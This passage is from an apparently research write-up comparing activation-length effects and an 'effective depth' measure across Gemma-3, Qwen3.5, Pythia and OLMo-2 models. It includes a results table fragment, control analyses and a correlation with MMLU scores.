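| Gemma-3-4B | 2.2 | 35.0 | 30.8 | 23.4 |
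| Gemma-3-12B | −17.0 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −8.3 | 25.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

In Qwen3.5, the ordinary gap falls from 44% to 31% as the model grows, but it stays at 43% to 45% when all token activations have the same length. In Pythia, the ordinary gap falls slightly between the smallest and largest models, but the equal-length gap rises from 30% to 42%. So in both families, the apparent effect of size depends on how much long activations count. In the three OLMo-2 models, where the first token's activation is at most 2.7 times the usual length, giving all activations the same length changes the gap by only about 0.1 percentage points.

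The controls don't always agree. Pythia-70M's result changes sign in the opposite direction when only the second token counts, but that control discards the rest of the passage as well as the first token. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap is 3% after removing PC1 and 28% after removing three components, so removing PC1 alone isn't always enough.

Dividing effective depth by the number of layers adds another distortion. The reference value of effective depth is always below 2, so the ratio tends to shrink as models get deeper. Effective depth rises from 1.08 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, to 1.34 in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64, but the ratio falls from 0.045 to 0.021. Across the five Qwen3.5 models, a lower ratio goes with better results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.90). Gahtan and colleagues caution that size and depth change along with the ratio, and they don't treat effective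 depth as a measure of ability.
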